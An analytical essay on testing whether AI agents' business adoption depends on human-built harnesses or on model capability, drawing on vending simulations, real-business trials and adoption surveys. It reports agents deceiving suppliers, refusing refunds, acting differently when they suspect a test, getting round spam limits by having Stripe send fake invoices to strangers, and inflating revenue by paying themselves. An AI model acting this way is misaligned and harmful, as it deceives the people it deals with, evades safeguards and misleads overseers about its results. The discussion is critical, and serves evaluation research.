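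Some of the money in the simulation comes from conduct that a real firm couldn't allow. Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had never paid for, Opus 5.5 invented prices from earlier suppliers to get a discount, and Grok 4.7 refused most refunds. A real supplier might stop delivering or sue. Andon Labs doesn't list the shop's reputation among the factors that drive sales, so refusing refunds may cost the agent less than it would cost a shop whose customers all work in one building. A harness with a rule against lying could therefore be better even if it lowers the score.

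Models have also started to recognise the test. According to 新智元, Fable 5.2 recalled from the benchmark's paper that each product has a base level of sales and a set sensitivity to price. It suspected that bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers were part of the test, placed only small orders and paid 40% more than others for the same goods. Andon Labs thinks this caution explains only part of the low score. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that in Anthropic's own tests, Fable 5.2 and its sister model said they suspected they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic says this makes their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

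A model that suspects it is being tested can behave very differently. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) took a task that tempts models to cheat and added a line to the prompt saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The share of runs in which Fable 5.2 took a shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's share hardly changed. The result comes from a single task, and the blogger calls it very tentative. Still, if one line can have this effect, two harnesses with different prompts could differ in score because one makes the simulation more obvious. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Petersson gave this uncertainty as a reason for moving to real shops with real customers.

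The two methods probably work best in sequence. An experimenter can first remove the tools one by one in the simulation, which takes weeks and a few thousand dollars, and then use the limited time in a live shop to test the one or two that made the most difference. Tools for dealing with pushy customers have to be tested in a live shop from the start, because nobody in the simulation asks for free goods.

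## Testing whether agents can build the tooling themselves

In Project Vend, people wrote nearly all the tools the agent used. According to the construction version of the claim, people had to write them because agents can't. An experimenter can test this by giving an agent general-purpose resources, such as a computer, some money and an email address, but nothing that people made for the task. The experimenter then records what the agent builds and how well the agent does the job with it.

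### Building first, then working

Splitting the test into two phases helps. In the first, the wholesaler's agent might spend a week with last quarter's invoices, writing whatever tools and notes it likes. The experimenter then freezes these and gives them to a fresh copy of the agent, which processes this month's invoices with no memory of that week. If the fresh copy does well, the gain comes from the tools and notes. If only the original copy does well, it learned something it never wrote down, which the firm would lose as soon as the agent's context filled up.

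The result also depends on how much feedback the agent gets about its mistakes. If the practice invoices come with the right answers, people have already done the work of detecting errors, as they did with the freight tax code. Without those answers, the agent has to detect its own errors. Evaluators should report which of these two tests the agent passed.

An agent with money can also buy tools, for example by subscribing to a service that reads scanned invoices. The firm would not object, and the agent still has to realise that it needs the service, find it and connect it, but somebody else built it. The record should show whether the agent wrote, bought or downloaded each tool, because an agent that mostly buys its tools can only move into trades where somebody already sells them.

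### The recovered share

A simple ratio can express how much of the programmers' work the agent replaced. It is a proposal, not an established statistic, and might be called the *recovered share*. Let $s_0$ be the success rate in the minimal harness, $s_B$ the rate with self-built tooling and $s_T$ the rate in the tailored harness. The recovered share is then

$$R = \frac{s_B - s_0}{s_T - s_0}.$$

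In the crossed design, the wholesaler's new model got 45% of the difficult invoices right in the minimal harness and 70% in the tailored one. If it gets 60% right with tools it built itself, it has recovered 15 of the 25 points between the two harnesses, a share of 60%. A share of zero means that its tools added nothing, and a share above 100% means that they beat the programmers' tools.

The ratio is much less precise than the three rates used to calculate it. With 100 independent invoices in each condition, its 95% interval runs from about 13% to 107%, so the agent might have replaced the programmers completely or hardly at all. With 400 invoices, the interval still runs from 37% to 83%.

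The ratio stops being useful when the tailored harness adds little or nothing. If the tailored harness had reached only 46%, the same 60% would give a recovered share of 1,500%, and at exactly 45% the formula divides by zero. The ratio is more misleading still when the tailored harness does harm. If the programmers' tools lower the rate from 45% to 40% and the agent's tools lower it to 35%, the recovered share is 200%, although both sets of tools made things worse. It is therefore best to calculate the share only when the harness gap is clearly above zero, and to report all three rates in every case.

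Even a well-behaved share depends on how good the programmers were, since careless tailoring on their part makes the agent look more capable by comparison. The share also leaves out computing time. Two agents may both recover 60%, one after an hour of computation and the other after a week.

### Fifteen businesses that lost money

The most open version of the test is to let the agent choose and build a whole business. Andon Labs did this in *Make Me a Million-Bench*, published in December 2026, with five businesses for each of three developers' models:

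| Developer | Losses of the five businesses | Average loss | Sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $18, $30, $64, $81, $254 | $89 | 0 |
| Anthropic | $95, $104, $134, $177, $503 | $203 | 11 |
| Google | $130, $265, $273, $303, $311 | $256 | 1 |

The businesses included a translation service, a shop for funeral programmes and one called Santa Picked Up, which made four sales and lost $177.

The conditions are less certain than the results. An AI-written summary of Andon Labs' page, on the digest site SnipVote, gives the starting capital as $1,000 each and the running time as 77 hours, and names GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 as two of the models. But it claims that only Claude earned revenue, while Andon Labs lists one sale for a Google business, so the summary's other details need checking too. If the names are right, these models were not outdated, since TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models*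 (2026) dates their releases to 17 and 9 November respectively.

All fifteen businesses lost money, so an agent that did nothing would have done better. OpenAI's model had the smallest losses but sold nothing, while Anthropic's made nearly all the sales and lost more than twice as much. Over three days, an agent's balance mostly reflects how much it spent. Orders or website visitors would be a better early sign of whether it had built anything that could earn money.

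### Two trials with a computer and a bank account

More is known about two similar trials earlier in the year. In Bottleneck Labs' *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, an agent called Saul had 24 hours to grow an existing iPhone app. Saul had a Mac mini with administrator rights, an email address and $350 in a bank account and on a card. The app went from 61 users to 66 and earned no new revenue. Saul spent $99.50 on a campaign that would pay 50 testers to buy the app. The $447 loss in the post's title presumably includes the model fees.

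Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes the larger trial. Each of seven models got $300, a Mac mini, 72 hours and the instruction "Make as much money as you can, starting now." People had also set up web search, a browser designed to get past CAPTCHAs, a bank account, an email address and an account with the payment company Stripe. The only revenue was $5 that Grok 4.5 paid itself. Together the models spent about $360 of their capital and ran up about $2,800 in model fees.

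Some of the agents built services. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 made CodeProbe, which audits public code repositories, and Grok made one that rewrites CVs. A developer publicly recommended CodeProbe in exchange for a free audit. But the agents lacked customers. The seven agents sent 2,797 emails and attracted 11 genuine visitors to their websites. If one visitor in fifty buys something, 11 visitors produce no sales about 80% of the time. The lack of revenue is therefore almost no evidence about the quality of what the agents built, though it reflects badly on their marketing.

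The agents also worked for much less than 72 hours. Almost all of them chose to sleep most of the time, and Meta's Muse slept for more than 40 hours in a row. Bottleneck Labs halted Qwen and Grok after recipients complained about spam.

Bottleneck Labs has a commercial interest in attention. Its site has a careers page and asks readers to subscribe, and titles about lies and spam attract readers. But it published the complete logs of the second trial, so anyone can check the details. Andon Labs has an incentive to show agents succeeding, because it offers a platform for running companies with them, and fifteen losses are bad publicity for it.

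### Why the losses don't point to missing tooling

The trials can't show whether these agents failed because nobody had built tailored tools for them, since none of the trials had a tailored condition. Suppose that a business in the minimal harness and one with self-built tooling both earn nothing. If tailored tools would have brought in $500, the recovered share is zero. If they would also have brought in nothing, the share is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The fifteen losses are consistent with both possibilities.

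After three days, it is also hard to tell a business that would break even in its third month from one that never will, and most people who start a company with a few hundred dollars would have little to show for it. The most useful comparison would have been with a person given the same money, computer and deadline, but nobody ran that test.

Andon Labs' vending simulation is a poor substitute for the missing tailored condition. GPT-6 Astra turned $500 into about $15,500 in it, but the agent had a year, a proven kind of business and customers who came without being sought out. Any of these, rather than the vending tools, could explain the difference.

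The agents also started with tooling that people had built. Bottleneck Labs built its own control software on top of OpenCode and connected several commercial services to it. Such software can take a lot of work. Andon Labs developed its own, Pion, internally for more than a year, according to the Russian technology site ixbt. The trials therefore tested whether agents could build a business on top of general control software that people had made. This is a reasonable test of whether agents can build the tooling themselves, as long as nobody describes them as working unaided.

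A better experiment would give the same models the same money for several months. Half of the agents would also get a working advertising account, a ready-made payment page and a mailing list of people who had agreed to receive offers. A few people would also work under each condition. The experiment would need many businesses, for the same reasons as with the office shops.

### Inability and lack of access

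Some of the agents' failures had nothing to do with their skill at building. Saul's day is the best-documented example:

| What stopped the agent | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| An anti-bot check kept it from posting on a patients' forum whose founder had given permission | Access |
| It could not post on Reddit or Product Hunt | Unclear: bot detectors, weak browser tools, or both |
| It could not log in properly to Apple's and Meta's advertising services | Access, or a fault in the set-up |
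| The bank's service for issuing virtual cards was broken | Faulty tool that people had supplied |
| The login for its other card expired, and it logged back in with the wrong email address | Faulty set-up, then the agent's own mistake |
| A bank transfer required login details that people had not given it | Access |
| The browser used up the computer's memory and froze its work for three hours, with no sign that the agent noticed the problem | Inability |

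The categories matter because they have different remedies. A better model might have noticed the memory problem. Bottleneck Labs could have fixed the broken card with an afternoon of testing, and it admits it had not tested this part of the harness well enough. Improving the model or the harness would not give an agent the legal right to use a bank login.

An experimenter can classify such an obstacle by having a person try the same step with the same equipment. If she fails too, the tool is broken or the permission is missing for everyone. If she gets through only because the website recognises her as human, the agent lacks access. The experimenter can then open the account for the agent and let it continue. If it still fails, it probably lacks the ability. Saul got around the forum obstacle by asking the founder to post for it, and he agreed. That counts as live human help, even though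 the agent arranged it and the helper had no connection to the experiment.

The shopping test in Marketing Brew's *What happened when an agency gave AI agents access* separates the two causes more clearly. The advertising agency Dentsu gave a credit card to two AI agents, one from OpenAI and one from Meta. They were able to shop online, placing 22 orders for a total of $1,845.64. Yet one retailer blocked all 158 of their requests, and another let through only three of nearly 150, or about 2%. The bank also flagged four payments as possible fraud, and Dentsu had to clear them by hand. The 2% figure mainly reflects the retailer's policy on bots, so it is a poor measure of how well agents can shop. Such policies can change quickly, and Walmart has already built a separate entrance for agents.

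Some barriers are deliberate safeguards, though. Qwen ran into limits on how many emails it could send, which exist to stop what it was doing. It bought a subscription to another email service and, when that blocked it too, had Stripe send 50 invoices, totaling $12,350, to strangers for work they had never ordered. Bottleneck Labs cancelled them all. The workaround succeeded technically. An experimenter who counts every refused request as missing tooling would treat spam protection as a fault in the harness and might reward the agent for defeating it.

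Whether to remove a barrier depends on the purpose of the test. Andon Labs runs its businesses to find out how far AIs can acquire resources on their own, according to *Andon Labs lance Pion, une plateforme permettant de gérer des entreprises*, a French news report. For that purpose, closed accounts and fraud checks are part of what is being measured. A test of whether agents can replace programmers should instead give them working accounts in every condition, so that access stays the same.

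### Harnesses that models write

Research on harness code avoids most of these problems, because a computer can score every attempt within minutes. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) used a coding agent, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, to improve harnesses automatically. The agent gets a folder with the code, scores and full logs of every harness tried so far. It reads what it considers useful, works out why earlier versions failed and writes new ones. The system runs these on practice tasks and adds the results to the folder. A typical search tries about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds.

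In one experiment the harnesses served a different model, GPT-OSS-120B. It had to predict criminal charges from descriptions of cases, diseases from symptoms, and the chemicals needed to make a given molecule. The average results on test questions that the coding agent never saw were:

| Harness | Accuracy | Added context (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 27.4% | 0 |
| Question with all the worked examples | 40.8% | 12,300 |
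| ACE, the best harness designed by people | 40.9% | 50,800 |
| Harness found by the search | 48.6% | 11,400 |

With the plain question as the minimal harness and ACE as the tailored one, the recovered share is 21.2/13.5, or 157%. If the minimal harness also includes the worked examples, ACE adds only 0.1 points and the share rises to 7,800%, so the warning about small gaps applies to real data too. Most of the lead over ACE comes from the legal task, where accuracy rose from 29% to 45%. ACE was two points better on the chemistry task.

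Even the 157% needs a qualification, because Lee and colleagues gave the coding agent the main existing harnesses, including ACE, as starting points for its search. They therefore showed that an agent can improve on people's work after reading it. To find out whether the agent could have done without that work, someone would have to repeat the search with only the plain question as a starting point.

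The coding agent wrote much better harnesses when it had the full logs. When it saw only the code and scores of earlier harnesses, the median harness it wrote scored 34.6% in the search. Adding written summaries raised the median only to 34.9%, but with the full logs it was 50.0%. This fits Osmani's view that good harness rules come from specific mistakes that somebody saw. The coding agent could find such mistakes by itself once it had a complete record and scores showing which runs had failed.

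Some of the gains carried over to other models. A single harness raised accuracy on 200 olympiad-level math problems by an average of 4.7 points across five models not used in the search. On the command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0, the search produced the best agent that runs on Claude Haiku 4.5. Results on held-out puzzle games suggest that transfer to new tasks is more doubtful. *TransHarness* (2026) identifies overfitting to benchmarks as the problem to solve.

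*Live-SWE-agent* (2025) is closer to what the wholesaler would want. It describes an agent that starts with little more than a command line and writes its own tools while it repairs software, with no search beforehand. The agent solved 77.4% of SWE-bench Verified and 45.8% of SWE-bench Pro, which its developers say was better than every open-source or commercial agent at the time. That is good evidence against the construction version for this kind of work. Calculating a recovered share would also require scores for the same model in the minimal harness and in a tailored one. If the model would have reached 75% on Verified with the minimal harness alone, the self-built tools contributed very little.

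*OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*, by Laurente-Ticong, reports an experiment by Robocurve in which GPT-6.2 Astra controlled robotic arms that had to stand three bottles upright. With the original controls, it succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts. New controls, developed with OpenAI's coding product Codex, let it send several commands without a new model reply for each one. It then succeeded in all 10 attempts, the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, and the cost per attempt fell from $164 to $13. But the researchers seem to have introduced the tools, so this is only partly self-built tooling. People may have noticed that the robot spent its time waiting, and an AI may then have written the fix.

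A better score also doesn't show whether the new harness lets a model do something it couldn't do before. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) tests this by running the original and the optimised harness several times on each task and comparing how often at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. Suppose a model books a certain kind of invoice correctly in 20% of attempts with the old harness and 60% with the new one. In ten independent attempts with the old harness, it would get at least one right 89% of the time, so the new harness mostly made an existing ability more reliable. If the model never gets it right with the old harness, more attempts won't help, and the new tools have added an ability. When the ability already exists, a firm with a cheap way to recognise a correct booking could pay for retries instead of a new harness.

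### The cost of searching, and what people still specify

If the wholesaler tries 60 harnesses on 100 past invoices at €0.20 per invoice, the runs cost €1,200, plus the fees for the agent that writes the harnesses. If the clerk needs 15 minutes to establish the right booking for each invoice, the search also takes 25 hours of her time, plus the time to write the scoring program. The two programmers worked for 12 programmer-weeks, or about 480 hours, so even a recovered share of 60% might be good value. The agent's fees could be substantial, however. In the most demanding experiment by Lee and colleagues, the coding agent read a median of 82 files per round, and testing one harness could generate up to 10 million tokens of logs.

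Picking the best of many harnesses also inflates its score. If all 60 were no better than the minimal harness, each would get 45% of invoices right in the long run. But if each were tested on its own batch of 100 invoices, the luckiest would score about 56% or 57%. Against a tailored harness at 70%, the recovered share would appear to be nearly half. Retesting the chosen harness on fresh invoices removes this error, which is why Lee and colleagues kept their test questions out of the search until the end. *HERO* (2026) took the same precaution on four sets of programming and database tasks. Its searches needed 4 to 11 rounds with three candidates each, and they kept the original harness if nothing beat it.

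People still make many decisions in such a search. In *Meta-Harness*, they chose the model, the practice tasks and the starting harnesses. They also told the coding agent which files it could change and wrote a check that each new harness ran properly. Other methods leave even more to people. *HARBOR* (2026) searches over the settings of an existing harness and doesn't write new code, so it can only find improvements that somebody has already provided a setting for.

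The most important thing people supply is a way to score the agent's work. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), software engineering suits self-improving agents because its feedback is frequent and easy to automate. A program either passes its tests or fails them. The wholesaler is in a fairly good position too, because it has years of past bookings, although an agent that learns from these will also learn the clerk's mistakes. A new shop has neither tests nor past bookings, and its profit takes months to become a useful measure. The coding results are therefore a poor guide to how soon agents will build their own tooling for running shops.

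A bad score can do more harm than no score. Saul had the task of growing a business, and when it couldn't find customers, it paid people to become customers. Grok's $5 payment to itself would have counted as revenue if a program had only added up the money coming in. At the wholesaler, a score that rewards paying suppliers on time would favour a harness that skips the warehouse check, because finding a missing carton delays payment. Before the search starts, somebody who knows the work should look for ways to get a high score without doing the job. Afterwards, the clerk should check a sample of the bookings that the program marked as correct.

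## Testing the claim against data on adoption

Testing the adoption version of the claim requires data on which firms started using agents and what had changed for them beforehand.

### Why a harness gap doesn't predict adoption

A tailored harness can make an agent much more accurate without leading many firms to adopt one, because a firm also needs other things before it can use an agent. Suppose an agent gets 200 invoices in 1,000 right with the minimal harness and 940 with the tailored one. Suppose also that 100 wholesalers have no agent, and 70 of them lack a tailored harness. Of those 70, 50 also lack something else, such as a bank that will issue the login or a manager with time to supervise. If a vendor gives all 70 the harness, at most 20 can start using an agent. The effect of a tool on adoption depends on how many firms were missing only that tool, which the harness gap does not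 measure.

A small gap can also matter more for adoption than a large one. If the clerk books 93% of invoices correctly, the firm might switch to the agent if a harness raises the agent's accuracy from 91% to 94%, but would not if a harness raises it from 20% to 80%.

Cost is another obstacle. In a McKinsey survey, about one in five respondents said that operating costs had limited their organisation's use of AI (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026, *The state of AI in 2026*).

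Users take time to trust an agent even when the software is ready. Claude Code asks users to approve each action unless they turn this off. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approvals about 20% of the time, and people with 750 sessions did so more than 40% of the time. Some of this difference may be due to selection, since people who distrust the agent probably stop using it long before they reach 750 sessions.

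Rules also affect adoption. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams that had put agents to work. In five cases, the agent had to fit into older systems and meet their security and compliance requirements, which limited what it could do or where the firm could use it. Finally, firms may have to rearrange the work itself. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), based on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, found that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI.

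### What deployed agents look like

Agents in real use are mostly simple and closely supervised. Besides the interviews, Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 people who build agents, between July and October 2025, and concentrated on the 86 whose systems were in production or in a pilot. Not everybody answered every question. Among those who did:

- 68% said that their agent takes at most 10 steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said fewer than five
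- 79% wrote their prompts by hand, in some cases with help from a language model
- 74% relied on people to check the agent's output

In 16 of the 20 interview cases, people had fixed the sequence of tasks in advance. In 17 of the 20, the team had written its own harness instead of using a ready-made framework. Most of the teams used commercial models without further training.

Anthropic's study of agent autonomy looked at 998,481 requests to use a tool in the traffic of customers who connect their own software to Claude. Nearly half of these requests were for software engineering. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of all the requests, and only 0.8% of the actions seemed irreversible. The figures are rough because Claude made the classifications and Anthropic can't see everything its customers built.

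This is good evidence that today's agents run inside a lot of human-built structure, but it hardly shows that they need it. Pan and colleagues deliberately studied systems that had reached users, and nearly all of those have a carefully built harness. Learning what the harness contributed to adoption would also require data on firms that tried agents with little tooling and firms that built the tooling and still gave up.

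McKinsey's survey includes firms at every stage, and its results can be compared with the previous year's. In 2026, 40% of the 595 respondents at organisations with revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. Among the 1,035 respondents at smaller organisations, the share was 22%, unchanged from the year before.

We would expect this difference between large and small firms if the fixed cost of a harness mattered, because a large firm spreads that cost over more tasks. The cost of running the models is a less likely explanation, since Tinkoff and colleagues found that similar shares of large and small firms had limited their use because of that cost. But the difference could also arise because large firms have more programmers and more business functions in which at least one agent might be scaling.

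### A new model in an unchanged harness

One way to separate the causes is to find firms that kept their harness and received a better model. If they start using agents much more, the old model was limiting their use. The comparison should include firms with the same harness that stayed on the old model, for example because their cloud provider offered the new one six months later. Without them, the estimate would also include the effects of anything else that happened in those months, such as a price cut or publicity around the launch.

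The test has its own bias, because a harness tuned for one model may not suit the next. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed ran old models alongside new ones because an upgrade could break their agents. A firm with this problem might use its agent less after an upgrade even though the new model is better. The test would then fairly measure what the new model achieves with an unchanged harness, but it would underestimate what the firm gains once its programmers adjust the prompts.

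Anthropic has published data close to what this test needs. It measured how long Claude Code works in each turn before it stops. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile turn length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth across model releases, and Anthropic argues that model capability alone would have produced a jump at each release. It concludes that existing models could work more independently than people let them.

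The smooth curve is decent evidence that something other than the model contributed. It's weaker evidence against the model than it looks, because users switch to a new model gradually and take time to learn what it can do, which would smooth out a jump. The harness also kept changing, since Anthropic improves Claude Code daily. The length of the longest one in a thousand turns isn't a measure of adoption, and the median turn stayed at around 45 seconds throughout.

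The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, covers usage before and after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5. One edition (Anthropic, 2026) describes November 2025, just before the release, and the next (Anthropic, 2026) describes a week in February 2026, as Opus 4.6 came out. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's new data shows AI skill builds over time*, the ten most common tasks fell from 24% to 19% of the traffic on Claude.ai, so usage became more varied. But the value of the tasks, measured by the hourly wages of people who do such work, fell slightly, from $49.30 to $47.90.

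Anthropic's explanation for the fall in the value of people's work is that later adopters bring everyday questions, such as sports scores and product comparisons. Better models are not a plausible cause. A before-and-after comparison has to follow the same users or firms, because newcomers would otherwise hide changes among existing ones. These two reports also had no comparison group, and they mostly describe conversations rather than agents.

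Public code might be a better outcome measure. Anthropic reports that the share of GitHub projects with signs of a coding agent has more than doubled since late 2025. GitHub records the date of every change and covers agents from many developers, so a researcher could check whether this share rises faster after a model release or after a new version of a harness. The doubling alone can't show whether new models or new harnesses caused it, because both were released several times in that period.

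### A connector that reaches some firms first

The opposite test holds the model fixed and changes the tooling. Suppose a vendor releases a connector that lets agents work directly in one accounting program. Firms that use this program get it in January, and firms that use another program don't get one all year. Both groups can rent the same models. The share of firms that use an agent for invoices changes like this:

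| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firms with the connector | 10% | 18% | 8 points |
| Firms without it | 9% | 13% | 4 points |

It would be wrong to credit the connector with all 8 points, because use also rose by 4 points where there was no connector. Better models, lower prices and general enthusiasm presumably affected both groups. A *difference-in-differences* estimate subtracts the second change from the first:

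$$(18 - 10) - (13 - 9) = 4 \text{ points.}$$

The small difference at the start, 10% against 9%, doesn't matter because the method compares changes rather than levels. The method does assume *equal trends*, meaning that without the connector, use in the first group would also have risen by 4 points. Nobody can observe this, but earlier data can make it more or less believable. If use had risen by 4 points in the first group during the year before the connector and by only 2 in the second, the first group was already growing faster. If that difference in growth had continued, the connector would account for 2 points rather than 4.

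Whether the assumption holds also depends on the scale. If use among firms without the connector had gone from 2% to 4%, the estimated effect would be 8 − 2 = 6 percentage points. But use among those firms would have doubled, while use among firms with the connector rose by 80%, and the estimated effect on the logit scale would be slightly negative. New technologies usually spread slowly at first and then faster, so groups that start at very different levels make poor comparisons.

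Because of sampling error, even a survey of 1,000 firms in each group before the release and another 1,000 afterwards would give an estimate of 4 ± 4.1 points, which is compatible with no effect. Surveying the same firms twice usually reduces this error. A more serious problem is that all the firms in a group share an accounting program. If the maker of one program raised its prices that year, the change would affect the whole group, and surveying more firms wouldn't average it out. A convincing study would need many connectors, released at different times for different programs.

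The main threat is that vendors build tools where models already nearly work, because that is where a tool will sell. Perhaps the vendor picked this accounting program because pilot customers were already getting good results with it. Use among those firms might then have risen by 7 points without the connector, with the connector adding 1. Equal trends in earlier years don't rule this out, because a new model may have only just made the work feasible. The vendor and the firms would then both be responding to the new model, and use would start to rise at about the time the connector arrived.

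The remedy is to find tools whose timing had little to do with demand. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) traces one possible case. An unofficial connector for Google Calendar appeared on GitHub in December 2024. Anthropic built one into Claude in April 2025, and OpenAI built one into ChatGPT in August. For about four months, ordinary users had this tool in Claude but not in ChatGPT. A researcher with usage data from both companies could compare how much scheduling work people gave to each product, using tasks unrelated to calendars to control for other differences between the products.

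An experiment would be better still. If Andon Labs admitted firms from the waiting list for its platform Pion in random order, those still waiting would be an almost ideal comparison group, though the result would hold only for firms keen enough to apply.

McKinsey's data nearly have the right structure, because 552 respondents answered in both years. The share stayed flat at small firms and rose 13 points at large ones. Comparing those changes gives a difference in differences, but it estimates the effect of being large. To estimate the effect of tooling, the survey would need to record which connectors each firm had and when it got them.

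*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) tracks the same employees over time and finds that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. Lasting differences between employees, such as skill, therefore can't explain the rise. But if employees chose when to adopt a tool, they may have done so when they got a project that suited it, and the project would explain part of the rise. The study's outcome is also output rather than adoption, and its result may not apply to other firms, since few resemble an AI developer.

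### Why a sound estimate still doesn't show necessity

If the equal-trends assumption holds and the connector added 4 percentage points, 14% of those firms would have used an agent without it. So 14 of every 18 users didn't need this connector to start, and the other four wouldn't have started that year without it. Some of those four might have built their own connector a year later, or adopted an agent once a better model needed less help.

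The firms without the connector still had the developers' general products, and some had paid programmers for a tailored harness. The comparison therefore measures what the connector adds to the tools people had already built, and no data on real firms can show how agents would have spread without any such tools. A small effect might mean that tooling hardly matters, or only that the firms had good substitutes for the connector.

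The effect also depends on more than software. A connector from a well-known vendor may come with a support contract, an audit log and a lawyer's approval, any of which could have persuaded the four firms. A vendor could test the audit log's effect by releasing the connector with and without it.

The claim also says that adoption depends on tooling *rather than* the model, so testing it requires measuring the effects of both. If the connector adds 4 points with the old model and 12 with the new one, 4 is a bad forecast for next year, although it was correct for last year. The crossed design works for firms as well as for invoices, using four groups that have either the old or the new model, with or without the connector.

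### Tasks with and without ready tooling

A third approach compares tasks at a single date, and asks whether agents do more work where tools for it already exist. Stein collected 177,436 tools that developers had published by February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to other software, and sorted them by the kind of work they support. His paper also gives figures from other studies that use the same occupational groups, which allow a rough comparison:

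| Occupational group | Workers worldwide | Published tools | Use of Claude through customers' own software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 1.8% | 65.8% | 51.7% |
| Office and administration | 4.8% | 2.9% | 15.1% |
| Arts, design and entertainment | 0.5% | 3.8% | 6.3% |
| Natural and social science | 0.5% | 3.5% | 4.6% |
| Education | 3.0% | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| All other groups | 89.4% | 22.5% | 18.1% |

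Agent tools and agent use are both heavily concentrated in computing, as the tooling explanation predicts. But software development happens entirely on a computer, and a program can often check the result. The people who build tools for agents are also programmers, and they probably start with their own work. Any of these factors could produce the same pattern even if tooling had no effect on adoption.

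Office work fits the explanation less well, because its share of use is five times its share of published tools. Perhaps much of this work, such as drafting a letter, needs no special tool, or perhaps firms write private connectors that never appear in a public list. Stein can't see private tools. He measures use of the public ones by downloads, which he could match to only 3,854 of the 19,388 packages, and he warns that downloads may mostly show what developers are trying out.

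A better test would compare tasks that a model does equally well in a minimal harness. Suppose it gets 45% of cases right in both bookkeeping and freight planning, but only bookkeeping has ready connectors. If 12% of bookkeeping firms use agents and 5% of freight firms do, at least the 7-point gap isn't due to the model being better at bookkeeping. The test would be stronger still if it used differences in tooling that arose before agents existed. Some trades have long used software that other programs can connect to, while others use closed systems. Firms chose that software without AI agents in mind, so their choices can't be a response to how well agents work.

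Comparisons between products have the same problem as comparisons between tasks. In the June edition of the Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) rated how much Claude decided for itself in each session on a scale from 1 to 5. Sessions in Claude Code averaged 0.37 points more than those in its chat products. The difference was still 0.26 points when only sessions with the model Sonnet were compared, so Anthropic suggests that the product matters more than the model. The typical blog post took 13 rounds of conversation in the chat products and one instruction in Claude Code.

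But people choose the product that suits what they want. Those who want to discuss each paragraph will open the chat, and those who want a finished draft may prefer Claude Code. The same ambiguity appears on a larger scale in an earlier edition, where Anthropic found that 77% of business use through customers' own software followed an automation pattern, compared with about 50% on Claude.ai. Firms that write software around a model presumably do so because they want to automate something.

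The arrival of Claude Cowork is more informative. According to The Decoder's *Claude Cowork's biggest use case is the mundane office work*, non-programmers had been using Claude Code for chores like sorting folders and writing spreadsheet formulas, although its command line puts many people off. Cowork then offered similar abilities in a familiar chat window. In a sample of 1.2 million Cowork sessions from more than 600,000 organisations in May 2026, about half of the use was business administration and writing, and only 8.7% was software development. This suggests that a tool's design affects who adopts it. To estimate by how much, Anthropic would have to find out how many of these people had used Claude Code before, and how fast office use was already growing.

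None of these studies set out to run one of the three tests. Each has part of what a researcher would need:

| Source | Test it could support | What a researcher would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | New model, same harness | Dates of model changes, and firms that gave up |
| Anthropic, on agent autonomy | New model, same harness | Users whose version of Claude Code stayed the same |
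| Anthropic, Economic Index | New model, same harness | The same users over time, and a comparison group |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | Connector reaches some firms first | Which tools each firm received, and when |
| Wilmers and colleagues | Connector reaches some employees first | Adoption dates that employees didn't choose |
| Stein | Connector arrives first, or tasks with and without tools | Data on users, and on how well models do without the tools |
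| The Decoder, on Cowork | Tasks with and without tools | Use of the same tasks before Cowork |

The Wilmers study comes closest because it has data on the same people before and after. AI developers could run all three tests with the data they already have on when each customer changed models and which connectors that customer switched on.

### The argument from complementary investment

Economists have a general explanation for why a useful technology can spread slowly. *The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) discusses *general-purpose technologies*, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer, which improve over time and are useful almost everywhere. To benefit from one, firms also have to invest in trained staff, new procedures and new ways of organising work. Statistics mostly leave out this investment, so measured productivity is too low at first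 and too high later. For example, the wholesaler's accounts for the spring would show 12 programmer-weeks of wages and no additional invoices.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this reasoning to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish advances in AI methods from the products built on them and from the adoption of those products, and argue that adoption can happen only as fast as people, organisations and institutions change. Their main precedent is electricity. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The large gains came when they rearranged the whole factory around electric power, which took decades.

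On this view, an agent's dependence on tooling is ordinary. Electric motors depended on wiring, and nobody took that as evidence that motors were weak. The view also implies that tooling is only one of several investments adoption requires, so most of the delay would remain even with a perfect harness.

Some of the recent data fit this well. In a survey by Tinkoff and colleagues, 6% of respondents credited AI with at least 5% of their organisation's operating profit and described its value as significant. Nearly three quarters of this group had fundamentally redesigned workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of the others. But the difference comes from only 92 people rating their own firms, and success with AI may lead to redesign as well as the other way round. At Anthropic, Wilmers and colleagues found that agents were working six hours for every hour that employees worked, and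 that human attention had become the bottleneck. Even employees in non-technical jobs would need half their week to read everything their agents produced, and staff have begun to build tools to keep track of it. So using agents heavily creates a need for further investment.

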